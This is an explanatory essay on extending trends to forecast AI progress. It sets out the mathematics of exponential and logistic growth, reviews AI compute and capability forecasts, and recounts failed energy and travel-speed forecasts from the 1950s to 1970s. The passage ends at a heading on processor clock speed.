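# Trend extrapolation in AI forecasting and the record of failed technology forecasts

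## What does extending a trend assume?

In trend extrapolation, a forecaster measures how a quantity has grown, assumes it will keep growing in the same pattern, and calculates its value at a later date. Businesses use the method for sales and stock levels, demographers for population, and engineers for the performance of machines. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters extend trends in the computing power developers use to train a system, the system's size, or the length of the tasks it can finish. They often use the result to estimate when AI will match human abilities.

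Trend extrapolation has a mixed record. Some trends broke soon after forecasters came to rely on them, while others continued for decades after sceptics expected them to stop. How far to trust an AI forecast of this kind depends partly on that record and partly on the forecast's assumptions.

*Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data* (Armstrong, 2001) defines pure extrapolation as forecasting a variable from its past values alone, on the assumption that it will keep behaving as it has so far. This method leaves out causes, but the US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns forecasters to consider the forces that produced a trend, because historical data become a poor guide once those forces change substantially.

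### Exponential growth and compounding errors

Most of the trends at issue in AI are exponential, meaning that the quantity grows by a constant percentage in each period. If x₀ is the starting value, g the growth rate and t the time elapsed, then

x(t) = x₀ · exp(gt)

where exp(gt) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power gt. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

ln x(t) = ln x₀ + gt

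which is the equation of a straight line with slope g. So on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100, exponential growth is a straight line, and anyone with a ruler can extend it.

The doubling time is the t at which exp(gt) equals 2, which is ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g. A quantity that grows 7 percent a year doubles in a little over ten years. AI trends are much steeper. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, models the growth of installed computing capacity with this formula and sets g at ln 2 / 6 per month, so capacity doubles every six months and quadruples every year.

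Trends seldom continue at the same rate forever. In *Ruthless Extrapolation*, the physicist Tom Murphy plots the time needed to cross the Atlantic on a logarithmic scale. Crossing speeds by ship improved by about 1.2 percent a year for a few hundred years. Extending that line to 2012 gives a 37-hour crossing, which no ship achieves, and leaves out aircraft. Aircraft speeds then improved by 5.7 percent a year until Concorde crossed in a little over three hours. Extending the aircraft line gives a 19-minute crossing in 2012 and one faster than light by 2200. Instead, Concorde cost too much to run, and crossings got slower again.

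Even when the growth really is exponential, a small mistake about its rate does a lot of damage over time. Suppose the forecaster assumes a rate g′ and the true rate is g. Dividing the forecast by the true value gives the size of the error:

exp((g′ − g)t)

When a forecaster misjudges the doubling time of an exponential trend, the error in the forecast also grows exponentially. If a hypothetical quantity doubles every 12 months, but a forecaster working from a few noisy years of data estimates 10 months, the forecast will be twice the true value after five years and four times the true value after ten.

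| Years ahead | True growth | Forecast growth | Forecast too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 64-fold | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 4,096-fold | 4 |
| 25 | 34 million-fold | 1.1 billion-fold | 32 |

An error in the growth rate affects a predicted date less than a predicted level. The forecaster in this example expects the 34 million-fold increase after 20 years and 10 months, but it takes 25 years, so a 32-fold error in the level corresponds to an error of about four years in the date. AI forecasts usually give dates, so they are less sensitive to such errors, but only while growth continues. If the quantity stops growing too early, it never reaches the predicted level.

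### Growth that levels off

The standard model of growth with a limit is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve with the formula

x(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness, and m is the time of the inflection point, where the quantity x reaches half its ceiling and stops accelerating. Long before m, the formula is almost the same as L · exp(k(t − m)), which is exponential growth at rate k. The growth rate is k(1 − x/L), so it is still 99 percent of k when x is at 1 percent of the ceiling, and 90 percent of k when x is at 10 percent. Early data from a logistic curve therefore look very much like early data from an exponential one.

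Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve, has reached a tenth of its ceiling, and appears from early data to double every year. An exponential forecast puts it at the ceiling after 3.3 years, when it is only about halfway there. After ten years, the forecast is roughly a hundred times the ceiling. Whether anyone could have predicted the slowdown from past data is a separate and harder question.

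### The basic terms of AI forecasting

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

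Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The compute needed to match its performance has since fallen by a factor of about three a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress.

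Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10 and extend it over a decade to get a ten-billion-fold increase. But they also cite research that puts the algorithmic factor at about 6. Using 6 instead of 3 doubles the yearly growth factor, so after ten years the two forecasts differ by a factor of about a thousand. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that these uncertainties compound.

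Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, but exact definitions vary. Genewein and colleagues require roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists definitions that range from doing most economically valuable work to matching the best experts at virtually every cognitive task. The wording makes a large difference to forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

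### Three assumptions

An AI forecast that extends a trend to date some event needs all of the following to hold:

1. The trend continues until that date.
2. The measured quantity tracks the ability of interest.
3. The forecaster knows the level of the quantity at which the event will occur.

A forecaster can be right about a trend and still be wrong about the event it was used to predict. For example, a forecaster might predict that training compute will quadruple every year, and that AI will be able to run a research laboratory once compute has grown a million-fold, which takes ten years. Compute could grow exactly as predicted and the forecast could still fail. The AI of year ten might answer exam questions superbly but be unable to manage a project, because compute did not track the ability that mattered. Or ability might rise with compute, but running a laboratory might take a thousand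 times more compute than the forecaster supposed. The event would then come five years late if compute kept quadrupling every year.

Extending a trend assumes that it will neither slow down nor speed up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI, into a single capability score. It finds a rise of 0.55 units a year and extends the line three years, to October 2028. It notes that the projection leaves out whatever drives the trend, so slower growth in compute would flatten the line, and AI that speeds up AI research would steepen it. Compute, in turn, can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the expense, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) observes.

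*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long a slowdown in compute growth could delay AI progress. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, spending on compute also produces algorithmic progress, which implies that the time horizon's growth must be proportional to compute growth. With OpenAI's projection of its own future compute as the input, the model predicts that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 80 percent reliability seven years later than it would if the old trend continued. Because the model excludes by construction a runaway acceleration through better software alone, and Whitfill and colleagues describe their experimental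 support as limited, the seven-year delay is best taken as an example of how much a forecast can depend on one input.

It is harder to check whether the measured quantity tracks the ability of interest. Genewein and colleagues consider it fairly tractable to predict the amount of future compute, but hard to predict what capabilities it will produce. Sarma and colleagues doubt that benchmark scores reveal much about general intelligence. Scores rise faster than ability if developers tune their systems to a popular test or if test questions leak into the training data.

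The conclusion can depend on the choice of measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* compares the most advanced models with cheaper ones that follow the same trend more slowly. It uses that trend to calculate the time horizon and the chance of success on tasks of four minutes, one hour and four hours. The cheaper models catch up on some of these measures but not others, because a success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, while a time horizon can keep lengthening.

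Steady growth in an input need not produce steady progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a case in which compute doubles every six months throughout, but better AI also speeds up research. The model's capability index takes about 15 months to cover the first half of its range and about 3 months to cover the rest. A straight line drawn through the first year of that index would put the end date much too late. These results come from a chosen set of equations, and nobody has observed such a jump.

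Extending a trend to predict an event also means assuming the level at which the event occurs. Some forecasts base this threshold on the human brain and assume that human-level AI will arrive when machines have comparable computing power. According to Sarma and colleagues, estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of ten or more, and the step from brain-sized compute to human-level AI is also an assumption. If the true threshold is higher than the assumed one by a factor of c, the event comes later by ln c / g, where g is the continuous growth rate. For a thousand-fold error, the delay is 3 years when the quantity grows tenfold a year, 5 years when it grows fourfold a year, and 17 years when it grows 50% a year. The same error shifts the date less when growth is faster, which is one reason forecasters can disagree wildly about the brain and still give dates that are not very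 far apart.

### Why people extrapolate

Extrapolation is popular despite these problems partly because it is quick and inexpensive, and two people using the same data and formula get the same answer. Armstrong adds that it can be less biased than the judgement of experts, who may be optimistic or have something to gain. It is also easy to check whether each new data point falls near the line.

Simple extrapolation works fairly well over short periods. Armstrong reviewed 32 studies that compared exponential smoothing, a simple extrapolation method, with more complex methods. The complex methods were more accurate in only 5 studies, no more accurate in 18, and less accurate in 9. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, reports the same pattern in the M and M3 competitions, in which researchers tested rival methods on common sets of data. But *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021)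 notes that more sophisticated methods won the later M4 and M5 competitions, partly by learning from many data series at once. Someone forecasting AI from one short series has less to gain from that technique.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of predicting the benchmark scores of leading language models, using data on 38 models. The test was a hindcast, which makes forecasts using only the data available at a past date and compares them with what followed. The most accurate method used only a model's release date to predict a general capability score, then converted that into a benchmark score. Its typical error was about 8 percentage points, compared with about 12 for predicting benchmark scores directly from training compute. Pimpale and colleagues suspect that the release date stands in for both growing compute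 and better algorithms. The error figures are noisy because few of the 38 models were the best of their time.

This may not hold over long horizons. Armstrong recommends extrapolation mainly for stable situations and short periods, and advises forecasters to damp a trend, letting its growth fade, the further ahead they look. He also warns that stated margins of error tend to be too narrow. In one study of telephone sales, ranges that should have contained 95 percent of outcomes contained 81 percent. Those forecasts covered 18 months at most, while the energy forecasts of the 1950s looked decades ahead.

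## What happened to the energy forecasts of the 1950s?

In the early 1950s, many officials worried that the world would run short of fuel. The Korean War had driven up the price of raw materials, and nobody knew how much nuclear power would contribute. Economists and engineers therefore projected energy use 25 or 50 years ahead, usually by assuming that it would keep growing with the economy. Their forecasts for 1975 were mostly close or too low, but many of those for 2000 were far too high. The largest overestimates came from forecasts made around 1970, after two decades of very fast growth.

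### The forecasts for 1975

In January 1951 President Truman appointed a commission under William Paley to study the country's future supply of materials. Its report, *Resources for Freedom* (1952), projected demand to 1975. The Paley Commission assumed that energy use would rise in step with gross national product (GNP), the total output of the economy, and that both would double in 25 years. That is growth of 2.8 percent a year, which later writers round to 3.

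Thirty-five years later, Hans Landsberg reviewed the projections as an economist at Resources for the Future, a research institute that grew out of the commission's work. Energy use had grown by 3.1 percent a year and GNP by 3.3 percent. He concluded that the commission had usually got the direction right, even where its numbers were off. *Resource Needs Revisited* (1975), by the economist Richard Cooper, seems at first to disagree, because it found that by 1972, three years early, the economy had outgrown the commission's projections in every category, usually by a lot.

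Cooper's categories are types of spending, such as construction and consumer durables, and not types of energy or material. The commission overestimated consumption of 17 of the 24 minerals he checked, even though the economy grew faster than it expected. For the fuels, his figures are:

| | Projected growth, 1950–75 | Actual growth, 1950–72 | Projected level compared with actual |
|---|---|---|---|
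| Coal | 54% | 6% | 45% too high |
| Petroleum | 109% | 137% | 12% too low |
| Natural gas | 142% | 282% | 37% too low |
| All fuels together | 97% | 112% | 7% too low |

The total was much better than its parts because the error on coal offset the errors on oil and gas.

The choice of end year explains most of the remaining disagreement. Cooper stopped at 1972 because, like 1950, it was a year of economic recovery. Energy use had grown about 3.5 percent a year by then, clearly faster than projected. Landsberg went on to 1975, a year of deep recession after a sudden rise in oil prices, and his 3.1 percent implies that energy use hardly grew between 1972 and 1975. He admits that ending in 1975 lowers the actual growth rates. The close match between the projected 3 percent and the actual 3.1 percent is therefore partly due to an oil crisis that the commission did not foresee.

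The forecast's accuracy was also partly due to errors that offset each other, and Landsberg commented that the commission's numbers were better than its reasoning. The commission expected 193 million Americans in 1975, but there were 216 million. It also underestimated productivity. Both errors lowered its energy forecast. But although the commission discussed how much more efficiently people could use energy, its calculations assumed no improvement, which raised the forecast.

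The commission did worse on electricity. It expected use to at least triple by 1975, which would require growth of 4.5 percent a year. Sales by electric utilities roughly quintupled, growing 6.7 percent a year. A utility that had built only enough capacity for a tripling would have met about 60 percent of demand.

The United Nations looked further ahead in a forecast for its 1955 conference on nuclear energy in Geneva. Bloomberg's *Over-Estimating the Short Term and Under-Estimating the Long Term* (2021) compares that forecast with what followed. World demand for "stationary power" was about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 1952. The UN expected 5,000 TWh in 1975, which was 7 percent too low, and 19,000 TWh in 2000, which was almost 49 percent too high. Those errors imply actual demand of about 5,400 TWh in 1975 and 12,800 TWh in 2000, and so the following growth rates:

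| | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–75 | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| 1975–2000 | 5.5% | 3.5% |

The UN forecasters expected growth to slow after 1975, the kind of damping that Armstrong recommends for long horizons. If they had kept growth at 7.2 percent a year, they would have forecast about 29,000 TWh for 2000, more than twice the actual figure. They were right to damp the trend, but their growth rate was still two percentage points a year too high, which compounded over 25 years into an error of 50 percent.

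The error is smaller if the UN forecast is compared with electricity generation instead of consumption. Pew Research Center's *Electricity generation has grown much more quickly in Asia than elsewhere* (2026) gives world generation in 2000 as 15,279 TWh, which the forecast exceeded by 24 percent. Generation is larger than consumption because power stations use some electricity themselves and the grid loses some.

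The term "stationary power" is also ambiguous. Bloomberg reads it as electricity, but it could include engines that drive machinery directly. The use of kilowatt-hours does not settle the question, because the economist Richard Tybout expressed all energy, even coal and firewood, in that unit in *Atomic Power and Energy Resource Planning* (1957). He took his starting figures from the United Nations' *Proceedings of the International Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1956).

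### The forecasts for 2000

The UN expected total world energy use to grow by about 3.5 percent a year, according to Tybout. For 15 years this looked much too low. Krymm reports in *The World Energy Context*, written in the early 1970s, that energy use grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1950 to 1970, from 2.6 billion to 7.2 billion tons of coal equivalent. He thought it might quadruple to 29 billion tons by 2000, but the world used about half that. Growth of 3.5 percent a year from Krymm's 1950 figure would have given 14.5 billion tons in 2000, very close to the actual amount. Raising the UN's growth rate after those 15 years would have made the forecast for 2000 worse.

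Palmer Putnam, a pioneer of wind power, wrote *Energy in the Future* (1953) for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). He argued that a prudent planner should assume exponential growth in demand and a smaller supply of fuel than the optimists expected. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg recounts in *Energy in Retrospect* (1990) that Putnam put the "maximum plausible" world demand at 436 quads in 2000 and 2,650 quads in 2050. (A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, or about 1.055 × 10¹⁸ joules.) Weinberg considered these figures extravagant, but the world used about 400 quads of commercial energy in 2000, so Putnam's upper limit for that year was only about a tenth too high. His errors also offset each other. He overestimated the growth of energy use per person, which he put at about 3 percent a year, and underestimated population, assuming that at most 6 billion people would be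 alive in 2050, a number the world reached around 1999.

Although the AEC funded his work, Putnam doubted that nuclear power could ever supply more than 10 to 20 percent of US energy. An opinion article in Common Dreams (2021) puts the recent share at about 8 percent. Putnam also warned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might change the climate.

Tybout's forecast of energy use in the United States shows how a careful economist of the time worked. He started with the period from 1900 to 1950, when national income grew 3.83-fold and energy use 3.48-fold. If output kept growing at 2.5 percent a year and the same relation held, energy use would grow by about 2.25 percent a year. But Tybout noticed that this relation depended on large gains in efficiency. Putnam estimated that the share of a fuel's energy that Americans put to use had risen from 11 to 30 percent in those 50 years, and that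 it would reach only 42 percent by 2000. With less improvement to come, energy use would have to grow faster, at about 4 percent a year. Tybout then lowered this figure because services need less energy than heavy industry, and settled on 3 percent, within a range of 2.5 to 3.5.

His middle figure works out to about 148 exajoules in 2000, but the country used about 103. Even the bottom of his range, 116 exajoules, was too high. The 2.25 percent he started with would have been almost exactly right, though partly by luck, since output grew faster than he assumed and energy use per dollar of output fell. His reasons for departing from the historical relation were sensible and specific, but departing from it made the forecast worse.

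*What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) follows such forecasts through the next two decades. In 1962 the AEC projected steady growth in electricity demand, with nuclear plants taking a growing share. According to Weinberg, it projected that the US would use 135 quads of energy in 2000 and have 734 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. The country ended up with about 100 gigawatts. Craig and colleagues say the AEC designed its projection to help sell nuclear plants.

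*Resources in America's Future* (1963), led by Landsberg, combined trends with engineering and its authors' judgement. Its forecast for 1980 was almost exactly right, because growth was faster than forecast in the 1960s and slower in the 1970s. Anyone checking in 1980 would have thought the method sound, but by 2000 the forecast was more than a third too high. Landsberg later wrote that forecasters are captives of the time in which they write, usually without realising it.

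Chauncey Starr, an advocate of nuclear power, relied on two straight-line trends, which Craig and colleagues take from a 1979 collection of his papers. The first was that energy use had risen in proportion to GNP for several decades. Starr extended this trend and assumed that GNP would keep growing at its old rate. The second was that the share of the country's energy used to make electricity had grown by 2.6 percent a year, which forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Extended to 2000, this line reached 50 percent, but the actual share was 33 percent. Starr did not consider where growth would have to slow, although a share cannot exceed 100 percent and his line would have crossed that limit in about 2027.

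The last official forecast before the oil crisis, by Walter Dupree and James West of the Department of the Interior in 1972, put energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules, nearly double the outcome. They assumed growth of 3.6 percent a year, about the rate of the previous 20 years. Their forecast implies a starting level of about 72 exajoules, from which energy use actually grew about 1.2 percent a year. Compounded over 29 years, the difference of 2.4 percentage points is enough to make a forecast about twice the outcome.

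| Forecast of US energy use in 2000 | Year made | Exajoules | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tybout, middle case | 1957 | 148 | 43% |
| Atomic Energy Commission | 1962 | 142 | 38% |
| *Resources in America's Future*, middle case | 1963 | 141 | 37% |
| Dupree and West | 1972 | 201 | 95% |
| Dupree, revised after the oil embargo | 1975 | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | 63% |

The errors assume that the country used 103 exajoules in 2000. Craig and colleagues also give 105, which changes little.

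The three oldest forecasts, made 37 to 43 years ahead, were more accurate than the three made 21 to 28 years ahead, although one would expect accuracy to improve as the target date gets closer. This is most likely because the later forecasters had watched energy use grow quickly through the 1960s and took that rate as normal. Journalists did the same. The New Republic's *Power-Hungry America* extrapolated from 70 years of growth, during which energy and GNP had risen "in lock step", to project energy use equivalent to 30 billion barrels of oil in 2000, or about 184 exajoules.

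Weinberg recalls a cruder rule from the 1970s, that the country's energy use in quads equals the last two digits of the year, so 78 quads in 1978. The rule was 12 quads too high by 1986, but its forecast of 100 quads for 2000 was close to the actual figure of about 98. It came that close because it added one quad a year instead of a constant percentage. Nobody had a good reason in 1978 to trust it over the forecasts in the table, so its success is mostly a curiosity.

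### Why growth slowed

In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States. The price of crude quadrupled within months, and a second shock followed in 1979. The United States used 74 quads of energy in both 1973 and 1986. Most forecasters had expected it to use about 115 quads by 1985. Growth later resumed, but more slowly than before.

The slowdown affected all the rich countries. Weinberg gives these growth rates for the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

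| | Energy use, growth per year | Economic output, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| 1970–75 | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| 1975–80 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 1980–85 | −0.2% | 2.1% |

Slower economic growth accounts for only part of the change. Between the late 1960s and the early 1980s, output growth fell by about 2 percentage points and energy growth by 6. The economy was also using less and less energy per dollar of output.

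Analysts disagreed about why energy demand fell short of the forecasts. Weinberg sorts their explanations into four groups and sees some truth in each. Economists pointed to slower economic growth and higher prices, since energy still cost about twice as much in real terms as it had 15 years earlier. Others pointed to the shift from manufacturing to services and to market saturation, because sales of new refrigerators and televisions add little to demand once nearly every home has them. Conservationists credited more efficient cars, buildings and appliances, along with government standards and a public willing to save energy. A fourth group thought that electrification had made industry more productive, so output rose without a matching rise in energy use.

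Prices alone cannot explain why the forecasts of energy use were too high. In 1979 the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson forecast energy use with a model that included prices, and the prices they assumed for 2000 turned out about right. Their forecast was still more than 60 percent too high. Craig and colleagues cite later work showing that models of this kind match actual energy use in 2000 only if they are given prices several times higher than the real ones. Something missing from the models had reduced demand, and the leading candidate is technology that improved in response to the energy crisis and kept saving energy after prices fell.

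Energy use per dollar of GNP was roughly constant from 1945 to 1975, and many forecasters treated this relation as a law. But Weinberg points out that the ratio had fallen from 1920 to 1940, so the older data already showed that the economy could grow faster than its energy use.

Some of the trends held. US electricity production kept rising almost in proportion to GNP through the mid-1980s, although total energy use did not. In 1973 both relationships to GNP looked about equally dependable, so a forecaster with only the two charts could not have told which would last.

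### The Henry Adams curve

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, instead argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018) that the trend was healthy and that leaving it was the mistake. He named the trend after the historian Henry Adams, who observed in the early 1900s that the world's coal output had doubled about every ten years since 1840. Hall estimates that the usable energy available to civilisation grew by about 7 percent a year for about 300 years: 3 percent from population growth, 2 percent from efficiency and 2 percent from greater energy use per person. In his chart of US energy use per person, a smooth curve fits the data until the 1970s, when the data level off. Hall blames the levelling-off for a slowdown in technology and wants the country to return to the curve.

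*The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph* (2022) objects to how Hall draws it. His vertical axis starts at 2 kilowatts per person instead of zero, which makes the rise look steeper. And the curve is not an ordinary exponential, because Hall added a constant of 2.5 kilowatts to one that grows by 2 percent a year. The constant matters more than it might seem. If y is the height of the curve in kilowatts, only the part above 2.5 is growing, so the growth rate of the whole is

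0.02 × (1 − 2.5/y)

This is 0.75 percent a year when y is 4 kilowatts, roughly the level of the 1800s, and 1.6 percent when y is 12 kilowatts, the peak in 1979. It never reaches 2 percent. The actual average for all sources of energy was 1.4 percent from 1897 to 1973, and it was lower over any longer period.

In his defence, Hall argues that firewood should not count. It was the country's largest source of energy until the 1880s, but people burned it mainly for heat, and he is interested in energy that does work. The distinction is reasonable, but it also makes the early growth look faster, because fossil fuels started from almost nothing. No single exponential fits the US data as a whole well, because energy use per person stayed level for a long time, tripled over about 80 years of uneven growth, and then slowly declined.

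Both sides agree that something changed in the 1970s, but they disagree about whether it did harm. The OECD economies grew by 2.1 percent a year in the early 1980s while using slightly less energy, so growth without more energy was clearly possible, though it was slower than before. Forecasters cannot tell from a fit to past data whether a trend will persist. Hall's curve, for example, seemed to fit for a long time but gave no sign of when it would stop fitting.

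### What the overestimates cost

Utilities have to order power stations many years before they need them, so they rely on forecasts to decide what to build. In the first nine and a half months of 1967, they planned 30 nuclear plants with a total capacity of about 25 gigawatts, Resources for the Future reported at the time. Meanwhile, the AEC kept raising its long-range projection of nuclear capacity.

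The International Atomic Energy Agency collected forecasts of how much nuclear capacity the US would have in 1980. The 1962 forecast was 40 gigawatts. Forecasts then rose to 95 gigawatts in 1966, 145 in 1967 and 151 in 1971, before falling to 102 in 1974. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 gigawatts. The oldest forecast was the closest, and the least accurate ones were made when reactor orders were booming.

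After 1973 the growth of electricity demand dropped to a few percent a year. Nuclear plants did not get cheaper as their promoters had promised, and by the 1980s utilities had stopped ordering them. The best-known failure was the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the Pacific Northwest. It began five reactors in the 1970s to meet the growth in demand its members expected, but completed only one. It cancelled two of the others in 1982 and defaulted the next year on $2.25 billion of bonds it had sold to pay for them.

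Trend extrapolation was only partly to blame. Construction costs also rose far beyond the estimates, and a reactor built before it was needed would have done much less damage if it had been cheap. The errors in forecasting demand and cost made each other worse, because a utility with slow sales growth had fewer customers to share the cost of an overpriced plant.

American utilities responded by relying less on forecasts. According to Weinberg, they turned to gas turbines of 50 or 100 megawatts instead of 1,000-megawatt stations, kept old plants running and paid customers to use less electricity. A company that adds capacity in small steps does not need to know what demand will be in 20 years. Weinberg worried that this approach would make electricity more expensive in the long run and increase the use of gas and oil.

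### Could forecasters have seen it coming?

Craig and colleagues blame the errors mostly on surprises that the models did not include. Forecasters between 1950 and 1980 assumed that relations within the economy would change only gradually, and they were much too sure of their results. When the US Department of Energy collected dozens of forecasts from the 1970s, actual energy use in 2000 was at the very bottom of their range. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* similarly says that the models of the early 1970s extended trends from a time when cheap oil gave people little reason to save energy.

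Those dozens of forecasters used much the same data and made the same assumption about energy and GNP, so a single change in the world proved nearly all of them wrong. Counting each failure as a separate piece of evidence would overstate the case against trend extrapolation.

The review goes further and argues that nobody can validate a long-range energy model. Here it draws on work by James Hodges and James Dewar of the RAND Corporation, for whom a validated model is one that deserves high confidence in its predictions. They set four conditions for this:

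1. People can observe and measure the situation.
2. Its structure stays the same over time.
3. Its structure also stays the same when conditions outside the model vary.
4. People can collect plenty of accurate data about it.

A satellite's orbit meets all four conditions. The law of gravity will be the same next year and does not depend on the price of oil, so a model that has predicted past orbits well will also predict future ones well. Energy use fails the second and third conditions. Starr's line relating energy to GNP had fitted for decades, but oil was cheap throughout. Neither the fit nor more data from the same years could show what would happen when oil became expensive.

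Landsberg's list of reasons why projections fail, published by Resources for the Future (1975), includes the habit of relying on relations that have been stable in the past but whose logic nobody understands. It also includes the difficulty of foreseeing changes in policy, which a forecast can itself help to bring about. If people believe a forecast of shortage and start saving energy, the forecast will turn out wrong, but Craig and colleagues would call it a success.

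More complicated models did not solve the problem. One study of electric utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982 found that statistical models with many economic variables did no better than trend extrapolation combined with judgement. The researcher Bill Keepin almost exactly reproduced the results of a multi-million-dollar international energy study with a hand calculator and a few of the study's key assumptions, so the model's complexity had added very little to them.

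A few people did better. Before the 1973 oil embargo, planners at Shell had written scenarios in which a handful of producing countries, above all Saudi Arabia, used their growing power over the market. The planners could not say when this would happen, but Shell's managers were readier for the embargo as a result. In 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins described a future in which the United States used energy far more efficiently, and his figure for total energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right. But he meant to show what was possible rather than what was likely. His scenario had energy use falling by the end of the century, when it was actually rising by 1.7 percent a year, and he expected far more renewable energy than the country got. With so many forecasts, one was likely to land near the outcome, so his accuracy on the total is weak evidence for his method.

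The best argument that energy demand can be foreseen comes from end-use analysis, which breaks demand down by who uses energy and for what. The analyst estimates how many homes have an air conditioner or refrigerator, how much electricity each appliance uses, and how both numbers might change. This can reveal limits that extending the trend in total demand would miss.

Air conditioning spread through California's Sacramento Valley from the 1960s, adding to electricity demand every year. By the late 1970s, nearly every household had it. The California Energy Commission reasoned that this source of growth was almost used up, and partly for that reason it correctly predicted that electricity demand would grow more slowly. The state's use of electricity for home air conditioning changed little between 1975 and 1999. The analysis also led to efficiency standards, which lowered demand further,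 and utilities cancelled many of their planned power stations.

Craig and colleagues note that this argument could have failed if people had built larger houses or kept them cooler. The Paley Commission had reasoned similarly about telephones. The United States had about 40 million in 1950, and the commission could not imagine Americans paying for more than 60 to 75 million by 1975. According to Cooper, they had 116 million by 1972 and were adding about 5 million a year. A house with central air conditioning has little use for a second system, but a family could put a telephone in every room.

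## Which other single-variable technology forecasts failed, and which held?

Energy use depends on the whole economy, so the forecasts of the 1950s could go wrong in many ways at once. Other forecasters have extended the trend in a single technical quantity, such as vehicle speed or the number of transistors on a chip. It is easier to see why a trend in one quantity stopped or continued.

### Speed of travel

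In May 1961 the magazine *Analog* published "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" by the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, recommends it as a classic of naive extrapolation, and later writers often say that Stine predicted faster-than-light travel by 1982. In an excerpt reprinted as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (Stine, 1961), Stine actually wrote that manned vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982".

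Stine plotted the top speed of each age: about 6 km/h on foot, 50 on a horse, 200 by train in 1905, and twice the speed of sound by aeroplane in 1952. Even on a logarithmic scale, his points curved upward. The growth rate itself was rising, and a curve like that can reach infinity on a fixed date. The simplest example is

v(t) = C / (T − t)

where v is speed, C is a constant and T is the final date, here 1982. Each time the remaining time halves, the speed doubles. If such a curve starts at orbital speed at the beginning of 1961, it passes the speed of light about five hours before the end. Stine thought the real curve was even steeper.

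Stine knew that no single kind of vehicle had improved like this. Each type got faster quickly until it reached its practical limit, and then a new type took over. The combined curve could keep steepening only if new types kept arriving in time. Stine admitted that he had no idea what the next one would be, but he took the curve itself as evidence that a major scientific breakthrough must be coming within 20 years.

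The novelist and critic Damien Broderick objects that the curve joins four or five unrelated histories. In *STINE* (1997), he also points to the energy required. Accelerating a 100-tonne ship to 99.99 percent of the speed of light takes about 6 × 10²³ joules, roughly 1,500 times the energy the world used in 2000. Stine had also drawn a curve for energy, which predicted that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the sun produces.

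The method had worked shortly before. According to Stine, the US Air Force's research office drew a speed curve in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed in late 1957. Sputnik did so that October. This account needs some caution because Stine gave it after the event and worked closely with a former head of that office. But expert forecasts from the same period certainly underestimated the pace of progress. Just after Sputnik, the director of a leading planetarium expected a manned rocket in 1968 and a Moon landing around 2000. Stine himself guessed that a man would be in orbit in 1967. The first man reached orbit in 1961, and the first Moon landing with a crew took place in 1969.

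Then speeds stopped rising. Propellers lose efficiency when their tips approach the speed of sound. A jet engine has to slow the air it takes in, which heats it, and at about three times the speed of sound the heat becomes very hard to withstand. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record as a series of such engine types, the last of which reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop the next one.

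The lack of paying customers mattered more than physical limits. The X-15, an experimental American rocket plane, flew at about 7,270 km/h in 1967, so a plane could fly at least twice as fast as the jet record. But few customers would pay even for Concorde, which flew at less than a third of the X-15's speed. In space, the Apollo 10 crew returned from the Moon at about 11 kilometres a second in 1969, and nobody has travelled much faster since.

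### Processor clock speed

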